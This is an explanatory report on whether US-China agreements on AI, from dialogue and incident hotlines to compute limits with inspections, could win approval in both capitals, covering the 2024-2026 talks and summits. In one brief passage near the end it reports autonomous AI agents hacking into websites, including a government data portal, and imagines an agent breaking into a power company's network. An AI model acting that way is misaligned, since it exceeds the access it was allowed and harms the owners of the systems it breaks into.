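# Whether US-China agreements on AI development could be politically acceptable to both governments

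## What an AI agreement would ask for and who in each capital must accept it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and since 2024 their governments have discussed managing some of its dangers together. Each wants its own companies to have the best AI models but worries that those models could create security threats that nobody can manage, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, published in May 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. By the end of 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI risks, warn each other of serious incidents and keep humans involved in major military decisions, but neither had accepted a limit on AI development.

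Most proposals for limits concern frontier models, the most capable at a given time, or compute, the computing power used to train and run them. A company's compute depends mainly on the number and quality of its advanced chips. Any negotiation over limits would begin with the US already restricting China's chip supply through export controls, rules that forbid selling a technology abroad or require a license to do so. Chinese officials call this containment, an attempt to hold back a rival's rise.

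### Six kinds of agreement

The possible agreements run from cheap to very demanding.

| Kind of agreement | What each government would do | What it would give up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange of views | Send officials to regular meetings | Little beyond their time |
| Incident warnings | Tell the other about serious AI accidents or attacks | Some secrecy about its own failures |
| Shared statement | Publish a common principle | Freedom to contradict it in public |
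| Parallel national rules | Enforce similar rules at home, each under its own law | Some freedom to regulate as it likes |
| Limits on models or compute | Stop its companies and agencies from crossing an agreed line | Possible commercial and military gains |
| Limits with inspections | Keep to the line and let the other country check | Those gains, and secrets about chips, models and data centres |

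The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to talks, warnings and statements. In September 2026 they established the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, named with the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, to exchange views. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly stated that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such arrangements are easy for both governments to accept because no company has to change what it builds.

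The two governments could agree to adopt parallel national rules for AI companies. Both might, for example, require developers to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, with neither government having the right to check the other's work. But such an agreement depends on domestic rules, and CSIS judged that neither government had a comprehensive framework for these risks.

Limits come in two main designs. A ceiling is an agreed maximum, the same for all parties, on the capability of models or on the compute used to train them. A speed limit caps how fast frontier models may improve but not how capable they eventually become. Both need verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so a government must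 rely on spies or send in inspectors. Inspections would make a limit believable, but they would also make it hardest to accept, because inspectors would see a good deal that has nothing to do with the agreement.

### Who must accept it in Washington

A US president can open talks and issue a statement without a vote in Congress. The approval needed for anything more depends largely on its legal form. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. An executive agreement also binds the country under international law but avoids the two-thirds vote. Presidents make some on their own constitutional authority and others backed by an ordinary act of Congress. A political commitment is a public promise with no legal force. It needs no vote, and the next president can drop it on the first day in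 office.

If an agreement sets limits, the president may have less choice about its legal form. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars the executive from obliging the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with new legislation, so President Nixon took the 1972 interim agreement on strategic missiles to both houses of Congress. It is unclear whether a cap on AI training would count as a limit on armaments, but senators who disliked the cap would surely argue that it did.

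The president would also need legal power over the companies that own the models, and the executive branch has some. In June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, and Anthropic responded by switching off access for everyone. Forbidding a company to train its next model would go much further and probably require a new law.

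Several departments would help set the terms. State Department officials would normally expect to negotiate, the Commerce Department administers the export controls, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would have to say whether they could detect cheating. The companies would also lobby. Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year (Chan 2026). Their shareholders would want to know how a ceiling would affect the return on that spending.

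Congress matters even when an agreement doesn't need its vote, because it can hold hearings, withhold money or write into law export controls that a president has offered to relax. Congress is also suspicious of Chinese AI. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can run or modify because the developers publish the trained parameters. In the foreword, the chairmen compare these models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which then took years and billions of dollars to remove. The report's recommendations include building an American alternative and penalising Chinese firms that copy American models.

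### Who must accept it in Beijing

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, formally ratifies treaties and important agreements. It follows the Communist Party's leadership, so Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party, make the real decision earlier.

Xi would still depend on other bodies, whose interests differ, for advice and for carrying out a deal. Diplomats at the foreign ministry run the talks and have an interest in keeping them going. The commerce ministry administers China's own export controls, including those on rare earths, and could be expected to ask what China would get on chips in return for an AI agreement. The Ministry of State Security hunts foreign spies, and an American inspector in a Chinese data centre would look much like one to its officers. The Cyberspace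 Administration of China, the internet regulator, already reviews many AI services before companies offer them to the public and would probably enforce new rules on models. State media editors would then have to present the deal, and after years of describing American chip controls as containment, they would find it awkward to present a cap on Chinese models as a fair bargain.

Outsiders see very little of the arguments among these bodies, and often only the outcome, so claims about who in Beijing wants what deserve more caution than similar claims about Washington. The US government licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to some Chinese firms, but CSIS noted that by May 2026 none had reportedly shipped, because the party had restricted the purchases. A concession that hurts an American president politically at home may not be one that Beijing wants.

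### Bargaining at two tables

The political scientist Robert Putnam called this kind of bargaining a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). Each leader negotiates with foreign counterparts at one table and with legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers at another. The negotiators reach a tentative agreement at the international table, and each must then get it accepted at the domestic one. Putnam called this second step ratification, by which he meant any decision at home that an agreement needs, whether or not anybody votes. Ratification in this sense doesn't require a democracy. One of his examples is Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty.

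A country's win-set is all the agreements that would win approval at home if people there could only accept or reject each one. A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

Suppose that the two governments have agreed on a ceiling but are arguing about inspections, which they rate from 0 (none) to 10 (foreign inspectors in any data centre at any hour). Chinese security officials will accept anything up to 4. The Americans want a treaty, which needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and the senator whose vote would complete that majority insists on at least 6. The win-sets, the ranges each side could accept, don't overlap, so the talks fail even if both presidents want a deal. If the US president offers a political commitment instead, the Senate has no vote. The president's own departments would accept 3 or more, so an agreement at 3 or 4 becomes possible. It would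 be weaker than the treaty, however, and a later president could abandon it.

The same example shows why a negotiator might welcome opposition at home. If Chinese officials know that the president would accept 3, they will hold out for 3. If the president can point to angry committee chairmen and say that Congress would block anything below 4, the Chinese may concede 4. Putnam found American negotiators using this tactic over the Panama Canal, when the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. But if the chairmen had insisted on 5, the two sides could not have reached a deal.

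Small win-sets also create a risk of what Putnam called involuntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because people at home refuse to deliver what its leader promised. In the 1960s, for example, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress never ratified the change. Chinese officials weighing an American promise on chips have to consider both this risk and deliberate cheating, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

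Putnam's main case, the 1978 Bonn summit, went better. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The three governments kept nearly all of these promises. Putnam argues that this happened because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding and used the summit to win the argument at home. By that reasoning, foreign pressure alone won't produce limits on AI, and somebody with influence in each capital has to want them for domestic reasons.

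### How far ahead the United States is

The terms each government would accept depend heavily on how far ahead or behind in AI it thinks it is. At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models probably trail the best American ones by six to nine months. The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar gap from 2023 to the end of 2025, when Chinese models were seven months behind on average and always between four and 14. Every model at the frontier of its capabilities index in that period was American. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

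The gap between American and Chinese models may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that China's lag of three to six months could stretch to nine, because the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms and American companies had got better at blocking distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47.

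Estimates of the US lead in AI depend heavily on the choice of test. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence in which the gap had shrunk from 15 percent earlier in the year. The 3 percent figure comes from a single benchmark, LiveBench, where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap is about 28 percent. Hindustan Times described work by the Norwegian researcher Havard Tveit Ihle, who found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. He suspects that Chinese labs tailor their models to the published tests, possibly without meaning to. The secret tests therefore seem a better guide to the size of the lead.

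Measuring a gap in months can also understate the difference in ability. In July, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, then a new Chinese model, on 41 recent software vulnerabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target, while the strongest models managed it about 20 times on average. Yet the gap in hacking ability looks ordinary when measured in months. The British institute, UK AISI, put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models in June, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.2's successor six to seven months behind.

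The United States leads China in chips by several years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 and that its chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reached the same 4 percent figure a year earlier, using very generous assumptions about Huawei's output. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's chips supply as much as two-thirds of the world's installed AI computing capacity. China is replacing American chips at home faster than it is matching them. Chan testified that domestic makers took 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023.

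Chinese labs have much less compute than the leaders but stay within months of them. Chan credits more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation. American officials are trying to block all of these except the efficiency gains, so the gap depends partly on US policy. The apparent gap can also change within months. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, and quotes the China scholar Samm Sacks calling the American lead "narrow and fragile."

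In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts hearing from several people in Washington that the United States should get further ahead in AI so that it would have room to slow down. None had a clear answer when asked how far ahead. If the required lead is always a bit larger than the present one, better measurements of the gap will not widen the range of agreements the United States would accept.

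### Four ways an agreement can be unequal

In an asymmetric arrangement, duties, costs, inspections or effects fall unequally on the parties. A draft that looks equal in one of these respects may be unequal in another.

Unequal duties are the easiest to see because they are written into the agreement. It might require China to accept tracking devices on imported chips while American data centres had none, or require American labs to pause while Chinese labs kept working. Opponents at home can easily quote such a clause, which makes it hard to defend. A government may still accept it if the other side makes concessions elsewhere in the deal.

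The same rule can affect the two countries differently. If both governments froze capability at the level of today's best American model, American labs would have to stop at once, while Chinese labs could keep going for the six to nine months it took them to draw level, and the United States would lose its lead. A speed limit could instead lengthen that lead. If all labs had to halve their pace, a seven-month gap would become a 14-month gap, since the followers would need twice as long to cover the same ground. But if the limit applied only to the leading models, the followers would catch up. The effects also depend on what each government wants from AI. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI than about using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. If he is right, a ceiling at the frontier would hurt Beijing less than Washington, while a ban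 on publishing powerful open-weight models would hurt Beijing more.

The same inspection rules can burden the two countries differently. American firms concentrate their chips in enormous data centres that are easy to find. Some of China's computing power comes from smuggled chips or is rented abroad, so a full declaration would mean admitting to the smuggling and naming the suppliers. But American labs have more to lose if an inspector copies something, because they keep their best models closed, while many Chinese developers have already published theirs. Each government could sincerely believe that it had the heavier burden.

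The last inequality is in each side's ability to cheat or withdraw. American officials would worry that China could hide a secret project because the state controls the press and courts, while a secret American project would probably leak. Chinese officials would worry more that the United States would openly withdraw. In 2018, President Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a political commitment made by his predecessor. American labs also have far more chips, so if they abandoned a ceiling, they could pull ahead again much faster than Chinese labs could follow.

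## The statements and channels agreed from 2024 to 2026

### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement

The two governments' first agreement on AI was to hold talks about it. Biden and Xi made the agreement near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials described it differently from the start. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) compared the summaries that each government published after the meeting. In the American summary, the leaders affirmed "the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems". The Chinese summary was vaguer and listed AI among subjects for cooperation, alongside counter-narcotics.

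The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, chaired them for the United States, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired them for China and brought officials from the science, industry and planning ministries and from the internet regulator.

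Each delegation explained how it saw the risks and what its government was doing about them at home. The Chinese delegation also objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI, in front of officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. They argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

No second round followed while Biden was in office. Neither government fully explained why in public, but several causes seem likely. The Americans wanted to discuss accidents and misuse and did not consider the chip controls open to discussion, while the Chinese saw the controls as the main AI problem between the two countries. In July 2024 China suspended separate consultations on nuclear arms because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. By then the US election was less than four months away, and Chinese officials had little reason to make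 concessions to an administration that might soon leave office.

Biden and Xi agreed at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' readouts included this one-sentence political commitment, which set out no procedure for carrying it out.

Neither leader conceded much. The Pentagon had adopted the same rule for American forces in its 2022 nuclear review, and Xi seems very unlikely to want to hand his authority over nuclear weapons to a machine. China's concession was to commit to the rule publicly, which it had been reluctant to do although American officials had been asking since at least that spring.

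Nobody outside the two command systems could check whether the promise was being kept. Suppose an AI-based warning system predicts that 40 missiles will land in eight minutes and recommends a launch. A president who approves the launch has kept the promise, even though the software largely determined the decision. To find out how much commanders rely on such software, an inspector would have to study some of either country's most secret equipment. The promise is still believable because each government has its own reasons to keep it.

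### Beijing, May 2026

Eighteen months passed before the next agreement. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed AI among areas with "good potential" for joint work, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases.

Neither government's main written summary of Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing mentioned AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) lists eight fields in which the countries would have more exchanges, from military relations to tourism.

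Officials disclosed the agreement on AI in spoken remarks instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would work on a "protocol" for keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. This was a response to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at breaking into computer systems had worried officials that spring. Shortly after the summit, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether the leaders had discussed working together on AI. He answered only that China supported international cooperation, according to The Express Tribune's *China says ready to work with all parties on energy security*. On 19 May, he said the leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development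 governance*.

Guo confirmed the dialogue but did not repeat Bessent's description of its purpose, speaking instead of "development and governance" and the well-being of the international community. Bessent's version is easier to defend in Washington because it targets third parties and requires nothing of the US government. But a serious protocol would restrict China more in practice. American labs can refuse a suspicious customer, but a developer can't take back an open-weight model once criminals have downloaded it. To keep powerful models from non-state actors, Beijing would have to stop its companies from publishing them. Guo may have had this in mind, or he may have been using the ministry's usual language.

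The two governments also made the talks part of what they call "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase they understand differently. In the White House summary, the relationship is based on "fairness and reciprocity". Wang Yi's much longer explanation includes respect for "each other's right to development", which Chinese officials could easily invoke against the chip controls. In September Guo called the AI dialogue "integral" to this relationship, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China could therefore use the phrase to justify suspending the dialogue if Washington tightens the controls, though it hasn't made that argument so far.

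### Washington, September 2026

The dialogue held its first session just before Xi's state visit to Washington, during a round of trade talks in the United States. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said it took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The AI talks had moved from the diplomats who met in Geneva to much more senior officials who were also negotiating over tariffs and rare earths. These officials can settle a question with a call to their president and can offer trade concessions in return for concessions on AI, but a dispute over tariffs could now also stop the talks on AI accidents.

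Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* quotes Bessent as saying that the U.S. had proposed the incident channel, which he called a "notification mechanism." The article describes him as an advocate of modest, voluntary guardrails in a divided administration. China accepted the proposal within a week.

Both governments published lists of what the summit had achieved. The table compares their entries on AI, using the American wording in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese wording in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

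| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which both leaders had agreed to use | "AI" |
| Talks | US-China SI Dialogue on risks and benefits | China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

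Apart from the name for the technology, the lines match so closely that officials probably negotiated them together. The name mattered to Trump, who thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Chinese officials let him announce that Xi had agreed to "super intelligence" but kept writing "AI" themselves. This difference is harmless, but it would be more serious if the two governments published different versions of a rule.

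The Chinese foreign ministry also published an account of the leaders' private conversation on 24 September. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes it at length. According to the ministry, Xi said that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI must stay under human control, and Trump replied that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that they should cooperate more on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so for a time the ministry's was the only official account of Trump's private remarks.

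Trump's public remarks were quite different. Some lawmakers and AI executives had urged him to seek a safety framework at the summit. Hours before the meeting, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China's position was the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He seems to have meant that the Department of Justice could handle any misuse under existing law. After the summit he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also ruled out sharing the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

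Xi's phrase "under human control" is compatible with Trump's refusal to slow AI development. Xi did not say which humans should control which systems, or how anyone would know if they had lost control. A Chinese company could train a far more capable model next month without contradicting him. The phrase restricts Beijing as little as it would restrict Washington, and because it comes with no test of control, neither government could accuse the other of breaking it.

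The leaders disagreed more directly about sharing. In the Chinese account, Xi said the right course was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which sounds like a complaint about the chip controls. Trump said he would "rather not integrate" because the United States was ahead by at least a year, maybe a year and a half. The best estimates put the lead at six to nine months. Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more leeway to approve talks on AI, as Chan observes in The Straits Times, but it also makes him less willing to make concessions in them.

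They also disagreed about where countries should make rules for AI. Trump had told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, and he answered that the UN should be the main channel. Beijing treats the talks with Washington as one forum among several, but they may be the only one Trump would accept.

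### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech nine days before the third summit, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected officials to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would be the most practical item so far, but it would carry some risk, because a good test for dangerous hacking ability reveals what the testers know about hacking.

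Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese users. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported in English that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The Chinese-language readout from the state news agency Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), quoted Trump as wanting more cooperation on agriculture, energy and "superintelligence". It used Trump's word when quoting him but "artificial intelligence" when quoting Xi, and it didn't mention guardrails or military AI.

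Trump told reporters at the White House on 20 November that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what these would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase "minimum guardrails", also without defining it.

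A guardrail could be anything from a promise to prosecute AI-assisted fraud to a ban on training models above a certain size. Either government could agree to the first without giving anything up, but the second would require major concessions from both, so we can't tell from the announcement alone what either has accepted. Trump's change of tone is more informative. In September he had wanted to leave everything as it was, and in Shenzhen he was still warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). A day later he was promising guardrails. KJZZ connects the announcement to his troubles at home, where a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director and voters of both parties had opposed unchecked data-centre growth. Such pressure could widen the range of terms Washington would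 accept. Still, the promise was one remark at a press conference, and Trump has changed his mind about AI before.

Bessent announced the military understanding on CNBC, also on 20 November, and described it in three ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes. The broadest was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved.

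How much the promise would restrict each military depends on whether it covers "any" military decision or only "major" operations. Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor, who would be too slow. If humans had to take part in any military decision, both navies would have to switch off that mode. If the rule covers only major operations, they can keep it, and probably also small drones that choose their own targets. The United States would give up little under the narrower rule, since Pentagon policy already calls for human judgment over the use of force. China might give up somewhat more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries.

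Even the narrow version would be very hard to check. An officer who studies the evidence for an hour before ordering a strike and one who approves 200 machine-selected targets an hour are both involved in the decision, and the enemy sees only the missiles in either case. Liao worries that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

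It is also unclear how firmly China has agreed. VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement issued after the talks, and Treasury Secretary Bessent, who announced it, has no military command. The official account includes only Xi's general line about human control. If China denied the Shenzhen understanding, the United States could cite only Bessent's interview as evidence. The 2024 nuclear statement covered much less, but both governments published it, so each can quote the other's words.

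### Whether the dialogue and the incident channel are working

Both governments had promised another exchange in November, but it isn't certain whether they meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen or a separate session. The Korea Times interpreted the American text as referring to the leaders' meeting, which Bessent said would advance the dialogue. But UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate session for 27 November and that officials were settling its agenda and participants. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as due that month.

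By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the session had taken place or who attended. It may have happened without a prompt announcement, as Chinese defence officials spoke publicly about a November meeting on military crisis communication ten days after it ended. But a vice-premier and a treasury secretary rarely meet without a statement, so a postponement or a lower-level meeting seems at least as likely. If the governments count Shenzhen as the promised exchange, they did what they promised, though the published result on AI was a few sentences long.

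US-China military talks are further along than the SI Dialogue, which has no published rules to review. Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and naval delegations met in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Shanghai delegations reviewed how both sides had followed an agreed set of rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027.

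The incident channel also seems to exist only as an agreement. The White House wrote in September that the countries had "agreed to establish" it, and Bessent used much the same words in November. Neither government has announced that the line is open, named the office that would answer or reported a test. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu, in comments to the news agency AFP carried by The Straits Times, suggested three possible incidents: a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, and a market crash.

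A working channel could help keep an AI accident from being mistaken for a government attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such an agent broke into the network of a Chinese power company, Chinese investigators would see an attack coming from American servers and might reasonably suspect the US government. An American official could use the channel to call first, explain that a company had lost control of its software and say which addresses to block.

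The Chinese official would then have to decide whether to believe Washington's account. The best evidence would be the agent's logs, but they would show exactly what the American model could do and which weaknesses it had used. Washington would have to choose between sharing the logs to be believed and keeping those details secret. The channel could therefore require the governments to give up more than any other promise made so far, though each can limit what it gives up by saying less.

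The burden would also fall unevenly. American companies build the most capable models, so many of the early calls would probably have to come from Washington. Anyone in the world can run a Chinese open-weight model, so the Chinese government might learn of an accident involving one from the newspapers, in which case it would have nothing to report but might still be blamed.

Neither government could easily tell whether the other was keeping this promise, because it would learn of a missed warning only if it discovered the incident itself. China would probably detect missed warnings more often than the United States would, since American companies sometimes disclose their own failures and American journalists look for the rest. A hotline is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a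 call from his American counterpart. Before the Washington summit, Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Trade will probably take up most of their time, because they have yet to settle the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and their trade truce runs out on 10 January. Neither government has published an agenda for AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. Officials could use that plan to define the guardrails, put the military understanding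 in writing or say who will answer the incident line. Settling who answers the line would be the easiest, since each government would only have to name an office and a telephone number.

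## The dispute over whether the talks should negotiate limits

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI but left the purpose of the talks open. Over the following months, American and Chinese analysts suggested several purposes. They disagreed mainly about whether the two governments should bargain, with each accepting a restriction because the other did, and about what should happen to the chip controls in the meantime.

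### Talks without bargaining

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), contains the most modest plan. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce dangers, without trading concessions. They would start with a short list of dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Red lines might come later, once the two governments had rebuilt a minimum of trust.

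MacCarthy and Schonander take the 2024 nuclear statement as their model because neither government's restraint depended on the other's. They say the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls much the same approach "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he expects each government to make the most important decisions at home and out of self-interest, and he considers a binding agreement a bonus. In a companion piece on Chinese agencies, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, he doubts that either government will say "We do X because you've promised to do it too."

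Sheehan also thinks the talks don't require trust. If Chinese officials say they take some danger very seriously, the Americans needn't believe them and could ask what the test consists of, what result would worry the testers, and who has the power to stop a release. Officials who had done the work would have answers. Sheehan admits that those answers wouldn't prove Beijing would act, but without such information, leaders in both countries will assume the other side is ignoring safety in order to win.

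No legislature would have to approve these exchanges, but the agencies might still struggle to carry them out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) notes that in June administration officials reportedly told CAISI, the US testing centre, to pause publishing its model evaluations. An executive order that month set up a classified benchmark for dangerous hacking ability. The administration would find it awkward to show Chinese officials methods that it was withholding from the American public. It might be easier to start with weapons risks, since neither government wants third parties to acquire weapons knowledge, and the US nuclear security agency has been testing Anthropic's models for it since 2024.

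China lacks an obvious counterpart to CAISI. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes and doesn't test models itself. The internet regulator runs mandatory testing, but Sheehan believes it has little experience discussing technical questions with foreign officials.

Beijing would probably welcome talks that required nothing of Chinese companies, and then complain about lack of access to American models. Chinese researchers argue that they can't judge a model's safety without using it, which in Washington sounds like a request for American technology. Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use its Mythos model, and the Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) ranks Mythos first among China's grievances.

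The best objection to technical exchange is that safety methods have other uses. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials once had a similar fear that if they gave Pakistan the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, it would feel more confident of its control and keep its weapons closer to launch.

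Sheehan replies by weighing the two effects. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he says, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. This addresses safety methods that also help train more capable models, but it doesn't really answer RAND, because an army that could finally rely on its models might put them in charge of more weapons even if the models were no more capable than before. Where sharing details of testing seemed too risky, Sheehan would also accept discussing general approaches, which is safer but would teach each side less.

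Sheehan grants that parallel action could be too weak, depending on how the technology develops. By September 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* was urging both governments to use the talks to explore slowing frontier development.

### Red lines and a crisis mechanism

Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who spent decades in government, wants the talks to produce rules. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal for a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines in five areas: cyber operations that use AI, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and use by third parties such as terrorists. MacCarthy and Schonander think the proposal is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase. The Asia Society roadmap, which draws on Triolo's work, expects technical channels, political supervision and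 a few narrow confidence-building measures to take shape over at least a year or two.

Several Chinese scholars want something similar. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the views of Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who would turn the nuclear statement into detailed working rules. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the governments would have to agree on which uses to forbid. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, by his colleague Xiao (2026), suggests that the two governments identify critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities that neither should carry out with AI. She would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

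Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would include incident reports, methods for testing models and red lines in nuclear command. But she insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept a passive role in a risk assessment system that the United States alone had defined. None of these scholars speaks for the government, and Xiao criticises Beijing for not publishing its own aims, which has left Americans to propose much of the agenda.

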